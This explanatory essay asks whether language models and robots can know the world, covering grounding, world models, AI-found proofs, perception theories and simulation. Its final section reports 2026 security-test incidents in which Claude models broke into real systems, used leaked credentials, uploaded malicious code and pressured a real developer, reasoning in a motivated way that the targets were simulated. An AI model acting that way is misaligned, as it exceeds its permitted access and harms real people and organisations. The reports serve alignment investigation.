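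A pure thinker would still have serious limits. It couldn't fully grasp redness or know how to ride a bicycle, and it couldn't think about Barack Obama by name, because nothing would connect it to him. If it could also read and write, it could borrow the name from other people, as Luke does with Peano, and learn history and science from them. Its grasp of redness would remain partial. Chalmers compares it to Mary, who in a thought experiment knows all the physical facts about colour but has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room.

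The argument depends on what we can conceive, which is an unreliable guide to what is possible. Chalmers knows of no human who has lacked all senses from birth. The argument is also mainly about what a being can think, not what it can know. A pure thinker could wonder whether anything outside it caused its thoughts, but it would have very little evidence either way. So a language model's lack of eyes doesn't prevent it from thinking about snow, but whether it knows anything about snow depends on what its training text contains.

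Yann LeCun thinks that text contains too little. In a 2022 essay that Chalmers quotes, LeCun and the philosopher Jacob Browning wrote that a language model's knowledge "begins and ends with more words". LeCun has since supported this with some arithmetic in talks. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours, and the optic nerves carry roughly two million bytes per second, which gives

$$16{,}000\times 3{,}600\times 2\times10^6\approx 1.2\times10^{14}\ \text{bytes}$$

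This is about as much data as all of a large language model's training text, which would take a person several hundred thousand years to read.

The comparison shows that vision supplies a lot of data, but the number of bytes is a poor measure of how much a learner can learn from it. A child who stares at a wall receives two million bytes per second and learns almost nothing. LeCun replies that repetition is useful, because a learner can train itself by predicting one part of the stream from another. But children born blind receive none of this visual data and still learn how objects fall, roll and break. Their example shows that counting the bytes of vision can't prove text is insufficient, though it doesn't show that text alone is enough, because these children also have touch and movement. LeCun's case is stronger when it concerns what people rarely write down, such as how hard to grip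 a wet glass.

According to Quanta Magazine, LeCun wants an entirely new architecture that doesn't generate text or images, while Google DeepMind and OpenAI are betting that a world model will form by itself given enough video, simulations and other data. Both sides expect to need more than text.

### What text teaches about colour and touch

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features of human concepts* (Nature Human Behaviour, 2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues tested how much language models can learn about human concepts from text. They asked several models to rate about 4,400 English words, using the same questions people had answered in two surveys, and compared the models' ratings with the human ones. One survey had 829 participants and the other about 3,500. Some questions were about feelings or abstract qualities, such as how pleasant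 or concrete a word's meaning is. Others were about how much people experience the thing through each sense, or through actions with a body part such as the hand or foot.

The models' ratings were most like people's for qualities that involve neither the senses nor movement. They were less similar for the senses and least similar for actions. Models trained on images as well as text gave visual ratings closer to people's than models trained only on text did.

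LeCun would predict this pattern, but the models were from the GPT-4 generation, so the sizes of the gaps are out of date. The models with and without images also differed in other ways, so the images may not explain all of the improvement. And because a model has no feet, it can answer a question about using them only by estimating what people would say. The study therefore measures how well text conveys human ratings, and doesn't directly test whether a model knows how kicking a ball works.

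Colour gives a cleaner test in people, because people blind from birth can learn about it almost only through language. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), Judy Kim and colleagues asked blind and sighted people for the usual colours of objects. Blind people were less likely to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. The researchers also asked whether two objects of the same kind would probably have the same colour. Both groups thought this was more likely for two bananas or two stop signs than for two cars, and they gave similar explanations: a banana's colour comes from its nature, a stop sign's has a purpose, and a car's is up to the buyer. Their answers were also similar for invented objects that nobody had seen.

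The blind participants shared the theory of colour but knew fewer of the individual facts. Reporting bias would explain this, since people rarely mention that a banana is yellow. A language model is trained on far more language than any person hears, so it can learn facts that appear only once in a million sentences.

Text also conveys how colours relate to one another. In *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces* (2022), Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave text-only models a few examples of colours, each with its name and three numbers for its red, green and blue components. The largest model could then often name colours that weren't among the examples. It did much worse when the researchers shuffled which numbers went with which names. The model therefore seems to have learned from text how colours are related, and to have used the examples to match those relations to the numbers.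 Chalmers cites this work as evidence that text-only models organise colours and directions in almost the same way as models trained on images.

*Learning to See Before Seeing* (2025), by Junlin Han and colleagues, reports more than 100 experiments on which kinds of text prepare a model for vision. The researchers trained language models on different mixtures of text, connected each to a network that encodes images, and then trained the two together on a modest number of pictures. Training on code, mathematics and academic writing improved how well the models later reasoned about pictures, and adding more of it kept helping. Descriptions of how things look also helped, but the benefit levelled off quickly. How well the models recognised what was in a picture depended more on the image network and the training with pictures.

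Chalmers adds that GPT-4's scores on standardised tests such as law exams were about the same with and without training on images. He argues that if a powerful enough model had complete text descriptions of every picture, the pictures themselves would not improve its performance on written tasks. The argument is sound, but nobody describes pictures completely. It also concerns general knowledge, which a model can learn equally well from many pictures or many sentences. A model can learn from last year's text that most cars are white, black or grey, but it needs new input to learn the colour of the car outside the window.

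### From watching video to moving a robot arm

A robot can use a camera to locate a cup, but it also needs to know how its own movements will change the scene. In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) explains that a model can learn how scenes tend to unfold from ordinary video, but to predict the effects of actions it needs recordings that include the actions. Such recordings are much scarcer than ordinary video.

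V-JEPA 2, a system Mahmoud Assran and colleagues at Meta described in a 2025 paper, gets around this scarcity by training in two stages. In the first, the researchers trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video. They hid parts of each clip, and the network learned to predict a representation of the hidden parts from the visible ones. It didn't have to predict every pixel, so it could ignore details such as the exact movement of leaves in the wind.

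In the second stage, they froze this network and trained another on less than 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm, about one hour for every 16,000 hours of video used to train the first. The second network received the representation of the current scene and the arm's movement, and learned to predict the representation of the next scene. It needed little robot data because the first network had already learned to represent objects and their positions, and the second only had to learn how the arm's movements change them.

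To give the robot a task, someone shows it a picture of the goal, such as a cup on a plate. If $z_t$ represents the current scene, $z_{\text{goal}}$ the goal and $P$ the second network's prediction, the robot looks for the movement

$$\hat a=\arg\min_a\ \big\|P(z_t,a)-z_{\text{goal}}\big\|$$

It tries many candidate movements in its model, samples new ones close to the best, and repeats this a few times. It then makes the best movement it found, takes another picture and plans again.

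Assran and colleagues tested the system in two laboratories that had supplied none of the training data. Without any practice there, the robot picked up and moved a cup in 80% of attempts and a box in 65%. The system took about 16 seconds to plan each movement, compared with about four minutes for a model that had to generate video of every possibility. A 2026 version, V-JEPA 2.1, raised the success rate for grasping by 20 percentage points. But the results depended on the camera's position, because the system had to work out from the picture alone how directions in the image corresponded to movements of the arm. The researchers had to try several camera positions by hand.

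These robots can act, which a system trained only on video can't, but acting helps them less than it may seem. The system learned the effects of actions from 62 hours of recordings in which people operated the arm, and this works only under the conditions that apply to any passive learner. When the robot drops a cup, it uses the next picture to change its plan, but its parameters stay the same, so it would make the same mistake the next day.

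A robot that learns from its mistakes needs many attempts, and real ones are slow, expensive and sometimes dangerous. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (Oh, 2026) explains how a world model can reduce the number of real attempts. The robot uses a limited set of real movements to learn a model of how its surroundings respond, then practises inside that model. It can also reuse the model for a new task by changing only the goal. But practice inside the model can't reveal where the model is wrong. If the model underestimates how slippery a wet glass is, every simulated attempt will repeat the error. The robot has to handle real wet glasses, and drop a few, to correct it.

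### Evidence that arrives after training

A deployed language model can receive new evidence without a body. When a user asks whether it is snowing in Oslo, the model writes a search query, an ordinary program runs it, and the results are added to the text from which the model predicts its answer. The model's parameters don't change, so this evidence is gone when the conversation ends unless someone stores it. A search usually finds more reports by people or other models, and these reports have the same weaknesses as those in the training data. A reading straight from the weather station has passed through fewer stages than these reports.

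Laboratory instruments can give a model evidence that nobody has put into words. eWeek's *Anthropic Says Claude Designed Protein Binders Validated in Lab Tests* describes a trial in which Claude received a short prompt and unformatted files from a contract laboratory's instruments. Claude had to work out an undocumented file format before it could read the data. It then put the purity of a chemical compound at 96.4%, while the laboratory had found 96.33%. Claude couldn't have known that sample's purity without the files, however much chemistry it had read.

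In the same trials, the models also designed binders, small proteins that attach tightly to a chosen target, as many drugs do. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* explains that the models chose where on each target to bind, ran existing design programs and screened the candidates. One setting allowed up to 12,500 hours of computing on advanced chips. The computing could only predict which proteins would bind, so a laboratory had to make them and measure whether they did.

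Training on the outcomes of tasks stores evidence more permanently, because it changes the parameters, but each outcome carries little information. If the model succeeds with probability $p$ and learns only whether it succeeded, an attempt gives at most

$$-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits on average. This is one bit when the model succeeds half the time, but only about 0.08 bits when it succeeds once in a hundred attempts. An error message or a photograph of the dropped cup can tell it far more, if the training makes use of them.

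Reinforcement learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton think this kind of training should become the main source of knowledge. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), they argue that a system that imitates people can't get far beyond what people already know, and that the best human data is running out. They want agents that keep learning over months or years, act through instruments and software as well as conversation, and receive rewards based on the results of their actions. For example, a fitness assistant could learn from its user's heart rate and sleep. In current training, a rater would more often judge whether the advice sounded good.

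Silver and Sutton support this by imagining models trained on human reasoning from different periods. A model trained 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by the actions of spirits. One trained 300 years ago would have used Newton's mechanics, and one trained 50 years ago would have used quantum mechanics. People got from each way of thinking to the next by making predictions and running experiments, and Silver and Sutton argue that AI systems will have to do the same.

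The history is persuasive evidence that experiments are needed, but it doesn't show that a model has to run its own, since it could learn from reports of someone else's. The case for direct experience is clearest for questions nobody has studied, such as which exercises suit one particular user.

Rewards based on measurements also have a familiar problem, since they can increase without the intended result. For example, a drug that slows the heart would improve the fitness assistant's figures without making its user any fitter. Silver and Sutton suggest letting the user's feedback adjust which measurements count. That should catch failures the user notices, but it reintroduces some of the human judgement they wanted to rely on less.

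"Welcome to the Era of Experience" gives AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system for mathematics, as one of its main examples of learning from experience. AlphaProof started with about 100,000 formal proofs written by people and generated another 100 million by trying out proofs and having a program check them. This is an impressive way to get beyond human data, but AlphaProof learned from a proof checker, which can respond to millions of attempts a day and is never wrong about the rules. A system learning about fitness would have to wait months to see the results of an exercise programme, and a person's heart rate depends on much besides exercise. AlphaProof's success is therefore weak evidence about how fast a system could learn about nature in the same way.

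### New theorems from old premises

Mathematics needs no new evidence about the world. Suppose that $T$ is a theorem, so that it is true whatever the world state W happens to be. Learning $T$ can't rule out any world state, and the mutual information is

$$I(W;T)=0$$

A being with unlimited computing power would learn nothing from a proof. But people and models can know a theory's axioms without knowing whether a given statement follows from them, so a proof gives them more of what Yilun Xu and colleagues call usable information.

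A counterexample from July 2026 shows that an answer can be much harder to find than to check. Under the Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, a polynomial map must have a polynomial inverse if a certain determinant computed from it is a nonzero constant. The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* reports that the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Fable 5 found a three-dimensional map that has such a determinant but no inverse. The announcement was 216 characters long. Anyone who knows enough algebra can calculate the determinant, and two different inputs with the same output are enough to prove that the map has no inverse. The map always had these properties, but nobody knew where to look for it among infinitely many polynomial maps.

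In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers by one of its models. On 2 December, Anthropic published a five-page paper by Claude that settled the invariant subspace problem. The problem concerns infinite lists of numbers whose squared sizes have a finite sum, and linear operators, which are rules that turn one such list into another. For example, an operator might move every number one place to the right and put a zero in front. It turns lists that begin with zero into other lists that begin with zero, so these lists form an invariant subspace, meaning that the operator never takes a list out of it. The question was whether every bounded operator, one that can't enlarge any list by more than some fixed factor, has a closed invariant subspace other than the zero list alone and the whole space. A subspace is closed if lists inside it can't approach a list outside it.

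The answer to the invariant subspace problem is no. Matemáticas y sus fronteras' *¿Ha resuelto una inteligencia artificial el problema del subespacio invariante?* (2026) outlines the proof, which an internal research model found on 14 November. The proof builds an operator as the limit of simpler ones, each based on a larger finite-dimensional block than the last. It then assumes that the limit has a nontrivial invariant subspace and derives a contradiction.

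Claude drew on more than its training data to make the discovery. On 5 November, while working on the problem, it read a construction from one of OpenAI's October results. That result was about hyperinvariant subspaces, which every operator commuting with the original one leaves invariant. An operator can lack these and still have ordinary invariant subspaces, so OpenAI had solved an easier problem. Claude linked copies of the same block through small perturbations, whereas OpenAI's construction kept its blocks separate. Claude therefore combined derivation with new input, much as a human mathematician would.

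### What a proof checker contributes

Claude also wrote the proof in a form that Lean, the proof checker used for the LeJEPA theorem, could verify. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. People used to translate proofs into this form by hand. The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture about the densest way to stack spheres took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had produced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

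Like the proof, a checker adds no information about the world, but it removes the need to trust the prover. In 2013, Carl Cowen and Eva Gallardo announced a proof that every operator on this space does have an invariant subspace. Within days, readers found a gap, and the two withdrew the paper. A checker would have rejected the step with the gap. This also makes a checker useful in training, because it can identify which of a model's attempts succeeded even when no person could have written the answer.

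The checker can't verify that a formal statement means what people think it means. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right. In this version, $a^n+b^n$ never equals $c^n$ for natural numbers $a$, $b$ and $c$ and any $n$ of at least 3. But Lean's natural numbers include zero, and $0^3+0^3=0^3$, so the statement is false. Lean accepts it as a meaningful statement and would reject any proof of it. A misstatement that made the theorem trivially true would be worse, because its proof could be mistaken for a proof of something deep.

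Formal code may also prove less than a reader expects. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 theorems OpenAI released with Lean code, the code didn't even state the main result, though OpenAI hadn't claimed that it did. For example, one paper proves an algebra conjecture open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary.

For the invariant subspace problem, the formal proof differs slightly from the paper, for example by describing the limit in a weaker sense. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) therefore examined the statement separately. It expanded every definition and confirmed that the theorem is about the right kind of space, which matters because mathematicians had solved the problem for a broader class of spaces in the 1980s. Three different checkers accepted the proof. When the auditors deleted the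 word "closed" from the statement, the proof failed, as it should, because without that condition every operator on this space has an invariant subspace. Two papers from 2023 claimed the opposite result.

Someone has to compare the formal statement with the intended one. This is the only point where a formal proof depends on human interpretation, and it takes much less work than checking the proof.

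People can still learn about the world by combining theorems with observations. But a proof checker that confirms the LeJEPA theorem can't test whether any real street or robot arm meets the theorem's conditions.

### An enzyme without a known job

In September 2026, Anthropic announced a discovery that did depend on evidence from nature. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues describe using Claude agents to search DNA databases for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The databases contained 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins. According to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic says Claude discovered novel enzyme system* (2026), the agents identified 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed them to 20.

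One of the best candidates came from jumbo phages, unusually large viruses that infect bacteria. The gene for the enzyme was next to a gene for a partner protein and a long row of repeated units, each about 200 DNA letters long. Researchers first noticed CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing, as a similar row of repeats. Existing programs for searching such databases sort results by features chosen in advance, so they would miss a pattern that nobody had thought to look for. According to the agents' records, Claude noticed the repeats by reading the DNA sequence itself.

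This work resembles finding a counterexample in that the repeats were already in the database, Claude made them usable, and anyone can confirm that they are there by looking at the sequence. But the database's sequences are records of real viruses, which researchers collected and sequenced. No axioms imply that a jumbo phage has these repeats, so a model that had never seen the sequences couldn't have derived them, however long it computed.

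Yoon and colleagues also used data on which genes are active during an infection. In an infected *Staphylococcus* bacterium, the virus makes a lot of RNA from the repeats, which appears as separate pieces. The researchers suggest that the enzyme may work with a set of different RNAs. But the system's function was unknown when Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced the find, and it was still unknown in early October.

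Who found the pattern first and how much of the work Claude did are also disputed. Anthropic said its scientists gave "only high-level direction". Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) reports that a researcher in Copenhagen had described the pattern earlier in unpublished doctoral work. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that this researcher, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, called his result and Claude's "essentially the same finding" and said his team had shared its work with Claude. He didn't accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, but suspected that people had guided the search more than the company suggested. Anthropic has said that it didn't train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team can't read them.

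If information about the Copenhagen work reached Claude or the people directing it, the find is weaker evidence that a model can spot something new in raw data. The dispute doesn't affect whether the repeats exist, and settling it wouldn't show what the enzyme does.

Biologists will have to run experiments to find that out. They could delete the repeats from a virus and see whether it still infects bacteria, or put the enzyme into a cell without the rest of the virus and see what it copies. Each plausible function would produce different results, and the sequence doesn't guarantee that the most plausible one is right. A model can propose functions and design the experiments, and it could run them with laboratory equipment, but someone or something has to handle a real virus. Other laboratories also need to be able to repeat the experiment, because a contaminated sample can mislead a researcher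 whose reasoning is sound.

A claim about nature can follow correctly from false premises, so it has to be checked against observation, unlike a mathematical proof, whose premises mathematicians choose. In 1846, the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier used Newton's law of gravity and small irregularities in the orbit of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be. Johann Galle pointed a telescope there and found Neptune within one degree of the predicted position. Le Verrier later used similar reasoning to attribute an irregularity in Mercury's orbit to another unknown planet, which he called Vulcan. Astronomers searched for Vulcan for decades, but it didn't exist. The irregularity came from an error in Newton's law, which Albert Einstein corrected in 1915.

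## Are people any closer to reality than learned models?

People also observe the world indirectly. When Johann Galle confirmed that Neptune existed by looking at it, the sunlight reflected by the planet had travelled for about four hours before it reached his eye. Cells in his retina turned the light into electrical pulses, and his brain received only those pulses. If a language model can't know the world because it receives only encoded records, the same seems to be true of people.

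The parity argument spells this out:

- Anything that receives only signals caused by the world, and can't compare them with the world itself, has no access to the world.
- Learned models receive only such signals.
- So do people.

It follows that neither people nor models have access to reality. A sceptic can accept this, but most people are more certain that they know about snow than that the first premise is true. If they reject that premise, they can't dismiss a model merely because its input is indirect, and have to point to some other difference between models and people.

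*Building the Observer into the System* (2014) describes a general version of the third premise. In this version, an observer and its surroundings affect each other through a boundary, and the observer perceives and acts on only the boundary's inner surface. A person's boundary is roughly the sense organs and muscles, and a language model's is its input and output tokens.

### Appearances, signals and predictions

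In his *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant distinguished appearances, or things as we experience them, from things in themselves. He argued that space and time are forms of human perception, and that the mind supplies concepts such as cause. We can therefore know that snow falls and that warmth melts it, but not what things are like apart from our way of perceiving them. Kant still regarded appearances as real, so snow is an object in space that anyone can study, unlike snow in a dream. Scholars disagree about whether he meant two sets of objects or one set considered in two ways. On either reading, people know no more about things in themselves than a model trained on their records does.

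Indirect realists, such as John Locke on the usual reading, think we can know about a world outside the mind, but only by being directly aware of something mental that the world causes. In their classic argument, an oar in water looks bent but is straight, so we must be directly aware of something other than the oar. In a hallucination, there may be no outside object at all. On this view, we infer that the outside world exists because it best explains the order in our experience.

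A third view is that perception is a kind of prediction. In the 19th century, Hermann von Helmholtz described it as unconscious inference, and many neuroscientists now think the brain constantly predicts its own sensory signals and corrects itself when they differ. Suppose a driver in fog expects the next car to be 30 metres ahead, with a standard deviation of 10 metres. The blurred image alone suggests 50 metres, with a standard deviation of 20. If both follow a bell curve, the best estimate is

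$$30+\frac{10^2}{10^2+20^2}\,(50-30)=34\ \text{metres}$$

In clear air, where the image might have a standard deviation of 1 metre, the estimate would be 49.8 metres. Some supporters call perception a "controlled hallucination", and in this example light from the car controls it by correcting the driver's prediction. Pretraining also corrects a model's predictions, but those corrections depend on what somebody wrote.

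Direct realists reply that we perceive objects by means of signals and don't perceive the signals themselves. Someone who reads a letter through glasses sees the letter, and nobody sees their own nerve pulses. Illusions don't refute this. *Perceptual Precision* quotes the philosopher A. D. Smith, who defines an illusion as a situation in which "a physical object is actually perceived" but appears other than it is. On this definition, the person looking at the oar sees the oar, but it looks bent. Hallucinations are harder to explain, and some direct realists say that hallucinating and seeing are different kinds of state even when the person can't tell them apart.

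The direct realist reply is a good reason to reject the parity argument's first premise, because a long causal chain doesn't stop someone from perceiving the thing at its far end. The reply also removes an objection to models, since a system that processes tokens may still have states that are about snow. But it doesn't show that a model has such states. That depends on things like the states' history and function.

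### Ticks, frogs and fitness

Even if people perceive the world, they perceive only some of it. The biologist Jakob von Uexküll argued in the early 20th century that each species lives in its own perceptual world, which he called its *Umwelt*. A tick, for example, waits on a twig until it smells butyric acid, which mammals' skin gives off. It drops, uses warmth to tell whether it has landed on an animal, and feels its way to bare skin. The rest of the forest plays almost no part in its life. *Scientists in silico?* (2017) notes that bees see ultraviolet light, in which many flowers look completely different.

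The tick detects very little of its surroundings, but it may be right about what it does detect. The cognitive scientist Donald Hoffman makes a stronger claim, that evolution favours perceptions that do not match reality even within their range. He compares them to the icons on a computer desktop. A file's icon may be blue and in the corner of the screen, but the file itself is neither. The icon is useful because it hides the computer's circuits.

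Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) explain the idea in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* with a frog whose eggs hatch only in moderately salty water. If the frog could see only two colours, it would do best to see one for moderately salty pools and the other for pools that were too salty or too fresh. Its vision would then show whether a pool was good for eggs, but not whether it was saltier than another.

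*Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (Prakash, Stephens and colleagues, 2021) turns this into a theorem about two strategies. Let $p(w\mid x)$ be the probability of world state $w$ given percept $x$, and $f(w)$ the payoff in that state. The "truth" strategy takes the most probable state for each percept and chooses the percept whose state has the highest payoff. The "fitness-only" strategy chooses the percept with the highest average payoff:

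$$\sum_w p(w\mid x)\,f(w)$$

Suppose red berries have a 60% chance of being nourishing, worth 5 points, and a 40% chance of being poisonous, which costs 10. Brown berries are always worth 2. The truth strategy concludes that red berries are nourishing and eats them. The fitness-only strategy gives red berries an average of $0.6\times5-0.4\times10=-1$ and eats the brown ones. Across all possible payoffs and starting probabilities, the theorem says that the fitness-only strategy beats the truth strategy with a probability of at least

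$$\frac{|X|-3}{|X|-1}$$

where $|X|$ is the number of different percepts. For 11 percepts this is 80%, and for 101 it is 98%.

But the winning strategy uses accurate probabilities about the world. It wins because the other strategy ignores a 40% chance of poison. The theorem therefore shows that an animal shouldn't act on its single best guess, which is a much weaker conclusion than saying it should perceive the world inaccurately. Hoffman's side can answer that the animal needn't calculate any probabilities. Evolution could make red berries look bad without anything in the animal representing poison. That works as long as the animal uses berries only for food.

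Prakash, Fields and colleagues (2020), in *Fact, Fiction, and Fitness*, argue differently, by counting payoff functions. If more of a resource is always better, evolution can favour perceptions that preserve the order from less to more. But they prove that the share of possible payoff functions that fit this pattern shrinks towards zero as the numbers of world states and payoffs grow. For example, there are about 285 billion ways to assign one of 11 payoffs to each of 11 amounts, and only about one in 800,000 of these has a payoff that never falls as the amount rises. They prove similar results for other structures, including those needed to perceive rotations.

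The proof counts every payoff function equally, which is a questionable assumption about nature. In most of those 285 billion functions, the payoff jumps up and down at random from one amount to the next. Real payoffs often peak at a middle amount (both too little and too much oxygen can kill), but nearby amounts usually have similar effects.

Berke and colleagues accept that evolution rewards only fitness, but question the assumption that an animal has a single goal. The same frog might eat larvae that live in fresh water, so it would also need to tell fresh pools from salty ones. They simulated creatures that saw each of 11 amounts of a resource as red or green and chose what to collect. The creatures always knew the current payoff function (what the resource was good for at the time), but couldn't change how they saw the resource. Their vision counted as accurate if they saw smaller amounts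 as one colour and larger amounts as the other. After 1,500 generations, accurate vision was the most common kind in 8% of simulations with one payoff function, 12% with five, more than half with 200 and 97% with 2,000.

The result depends on perception staying the same when goals change. Visual illusions suggest that it often does, since two equal lines can still look unequal after someone has measured them, but Berke and colleagues acknowledge that this is controversial. Their simulations also assume that amounts exist and have an order, so they can't test Hoffman's more radical suggestion that space and time are part of the interface.

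*Three Dimensional Spatial Cognition* (2024) makes a related reply about space. It accepts that shortcuts are enough for some tasks but argues that vision needs an accurate internal model of the surroundings, so "fitness needs truth". In the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, another critic asks what the Earth should look like to someone standing on it if they saw it more accurately. A round Earth that large would still look just as flat.

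In *Objects of consciousness* (2014), Hoffman and Prakash say that we must take our perceptions seriously but not literally. For example, someone who sees a cobra should avoid it, whatever is really there. Hoffman and Prakash also accept that perceptions carry information about fitness, and that fitness can count as part of objective reality. So even on Hoffman's view, people have some access to the world.

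The theorems and the replies also apply to models. The Othello networks that tended to group boards by their legal moves resemble the frog with one goal, while Richens and colleagues' theorem about agents with many goals supports the replies.

### Where the parity fails

People act from birth, so they can learn what their actions cause without relying on someone else's choice of what to try. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein put pairs of kittens in a small carousel. One kitten walked, and its movements carried the other around in a basket, so both saw much the same things. The walkers learned to guide their movements by sight, but the passengers didn't until they had spent some time moving around freely. A model that has only completed text differs from the walking kitten in kind, while a robot that trains on the results of its own movements differs in degree. Meta's robot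 system V-JEPA 2 is somewhere between these two, because it chooses its own movements but learned from recordings of people operating an arm.

People also inherit senses shaped by evolution among real cliffs and predators. According to *Sensory malfunctions, limitations, and trade-offs*, the philosopher Fred Dretske thought that this history determines what counts as a sensory error. If training can also give a model's states a function, as Coelho Mollo and Millière think, the difference between people and models here is one of degree. But it can be large, since pretraining doesn't reward survival.

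Someone who misjudges an icy pavement falls and gets hurt. If she falls because a language model gave her bad advice, she gets hurt and the model does not. Training can also correct a model's errors, especially when the reward depends on the results of its actions, so the difference in how mistakes are corrected is again one of degree. But if models feel nothing, they differ from people in kind, because no mistake can hurt them. This probably affects whether the truth matters to them more than it affects their ability to find it.

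The most important difference for knowledge is that a person can compare a report with the thing it describes. A woman in Oslo who reads "It is snowing in Oslo" can look out of the window. An indirect realist would say she is only comparing one representation with another, but the check is still useful because it is independent of the report. The light reaching her eye didn't pass through the writer, so the writer's mistakes can't affect it. A text-only model can compare reports only with other reports, which may share a source, but a model connected to a camera in the street can make the same check she does. People can't check most of what they know this way either, since few have seen Neptune and nobody alive has met Napoleon.

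### Vats and simulated worlds

An independent check is impossible if one machine controls every signal. In 1981, Putnam discussed a brain in a vat whose nerves a computer stimulates so that everything seems normal. He argued that if we had always been such brains, the thought "I am a brain in a vat" would be false. By externalism, a brain that has never had contact with a vat can't refer to vats. Its word "vat" refers at most to whatever part of the computer's program produces its experiences of vats, and the brain isn't inside that part of the program. The thought is also false when an ordinary person has it.

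This argument doesn't reassure someone who fears a scientist put their brain in a vat last night, because their word "vat" would still refer to real vats. Many philosophers also think a person could use the argument to prove a sentence false and still not know which situation they are in.

Chalmers offers a different reply, most fully in his book *Reality+* (2022). He argues that a lifelong simulation would be a real world made of bits. A person in it who believes there is a table in the room is right, because the table is a digital object that affects other things and persists when nobody is looking. They are wrong only about what tables are ultimately made of, as everyone was before the discovery of atoms. Critics object that a simulated storm gets nothing wet. Chalmers can answer that it makes things wet within the simulation, which is what "wet" means to the people there. The reply depends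 on his view that structure and effects are what make something a table or make it wet.

Neither reply helps someone who learned to speak in one world and then enters a simulation of part of it. Language models are often in this position because they learn words like "company" from text about real companies, and developers then test them on invented ones. A model that mistakes a real company for an invented one can do real damage.

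Nobody can detect a flawless simulation from inside, but an imperfect one contains clues. People can also tell more simply, by remembering how they got there, as a pilot remembers walking into a flight simulator. A model usually has no such memory and begins each task with someone else's written description of where it is.

### The break-ins of 2026

In 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real computer systems during security tests. The models' task was to find a secret on a fictional organisation's computers. They were told they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository and used leaked credentials to enter a real company's database. The model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated.

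Mythos 5 had good evidence that the systems it was dealing with were real. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model each result that its tools had returned during the incident, one at a time and without the context. The copies judged that 79% probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly recognised only about 1% as signs of the real internet, described 72% as part of the simulation, and didn't address the question for the rest. For example, when security companies' scanners installed its software, it treated them as part of the exercise. The model could therefore recognise the evidence, but rarely did so in context.

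Recognising that the network was real might not have been enough to stop the model. Anthropic reran part of the incident with clearer signs that the network was real. At one point, this raised the share of runs in which the model wrote that its target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but it still acted outside the test environment in about 45% of runs. Telling the model unambiguously that it had reached the public internet always stopped it from using its original route, although in 22% of runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. In another incident, Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company and attacked anyway, assuming that the company was part of the exercise.

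A similar incident occurred in July 2026 at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. This time the testers had deliberately allowed internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of 43 runs. In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the model had concluded that the code-sharing site GitHub was "genuinely real", but still treated the developers as part of the test.

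In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed this attack with a simulator in place of the internet. They edited a summary of the model's earlier work, adding up to 16 statements that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test, or that the internet was real. With about four of these statements, the model usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm a real person. But it continued the attack in every run, even with all 16. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to, it attacked in only 3 of 25 runs.

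Anthropic's unambiguous statement may have worked better partly because it was in the latest result the model saw, while the AISI researchers' statements were in a summary of past work. Anthropic found that a reminder of which systems the model was allowed to touch stopped it 90% of the time when the reminder came last, but 40% when it came three turns earlier.

Mythos 5 also gave bad arguments that the maintainer was simulated. It often inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers use such assistants. Järviniemi and colleagues found that all the clearly invalid arguments favored simulation. They call this "motivated reasoning" and think it probably came from a drive to complete the task, though they lacked the information about training needed to confirm this.

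The replay was a simulation, so a model that said so was right. In a separate set of 100 simulated security tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that its tools' results were fabricated. The other models, including Mythos 5, more often wrote that the online services were real. In one run, Mythos 5 took a security certificate as proof that it had reached the real GitHub, but the simulator had made up the certificate. A check that passes through the simulator can't show whether a service is real. Mythos 5 has therefore made both kinds of error, mistaking real systems for simulations and simulations for real systems.

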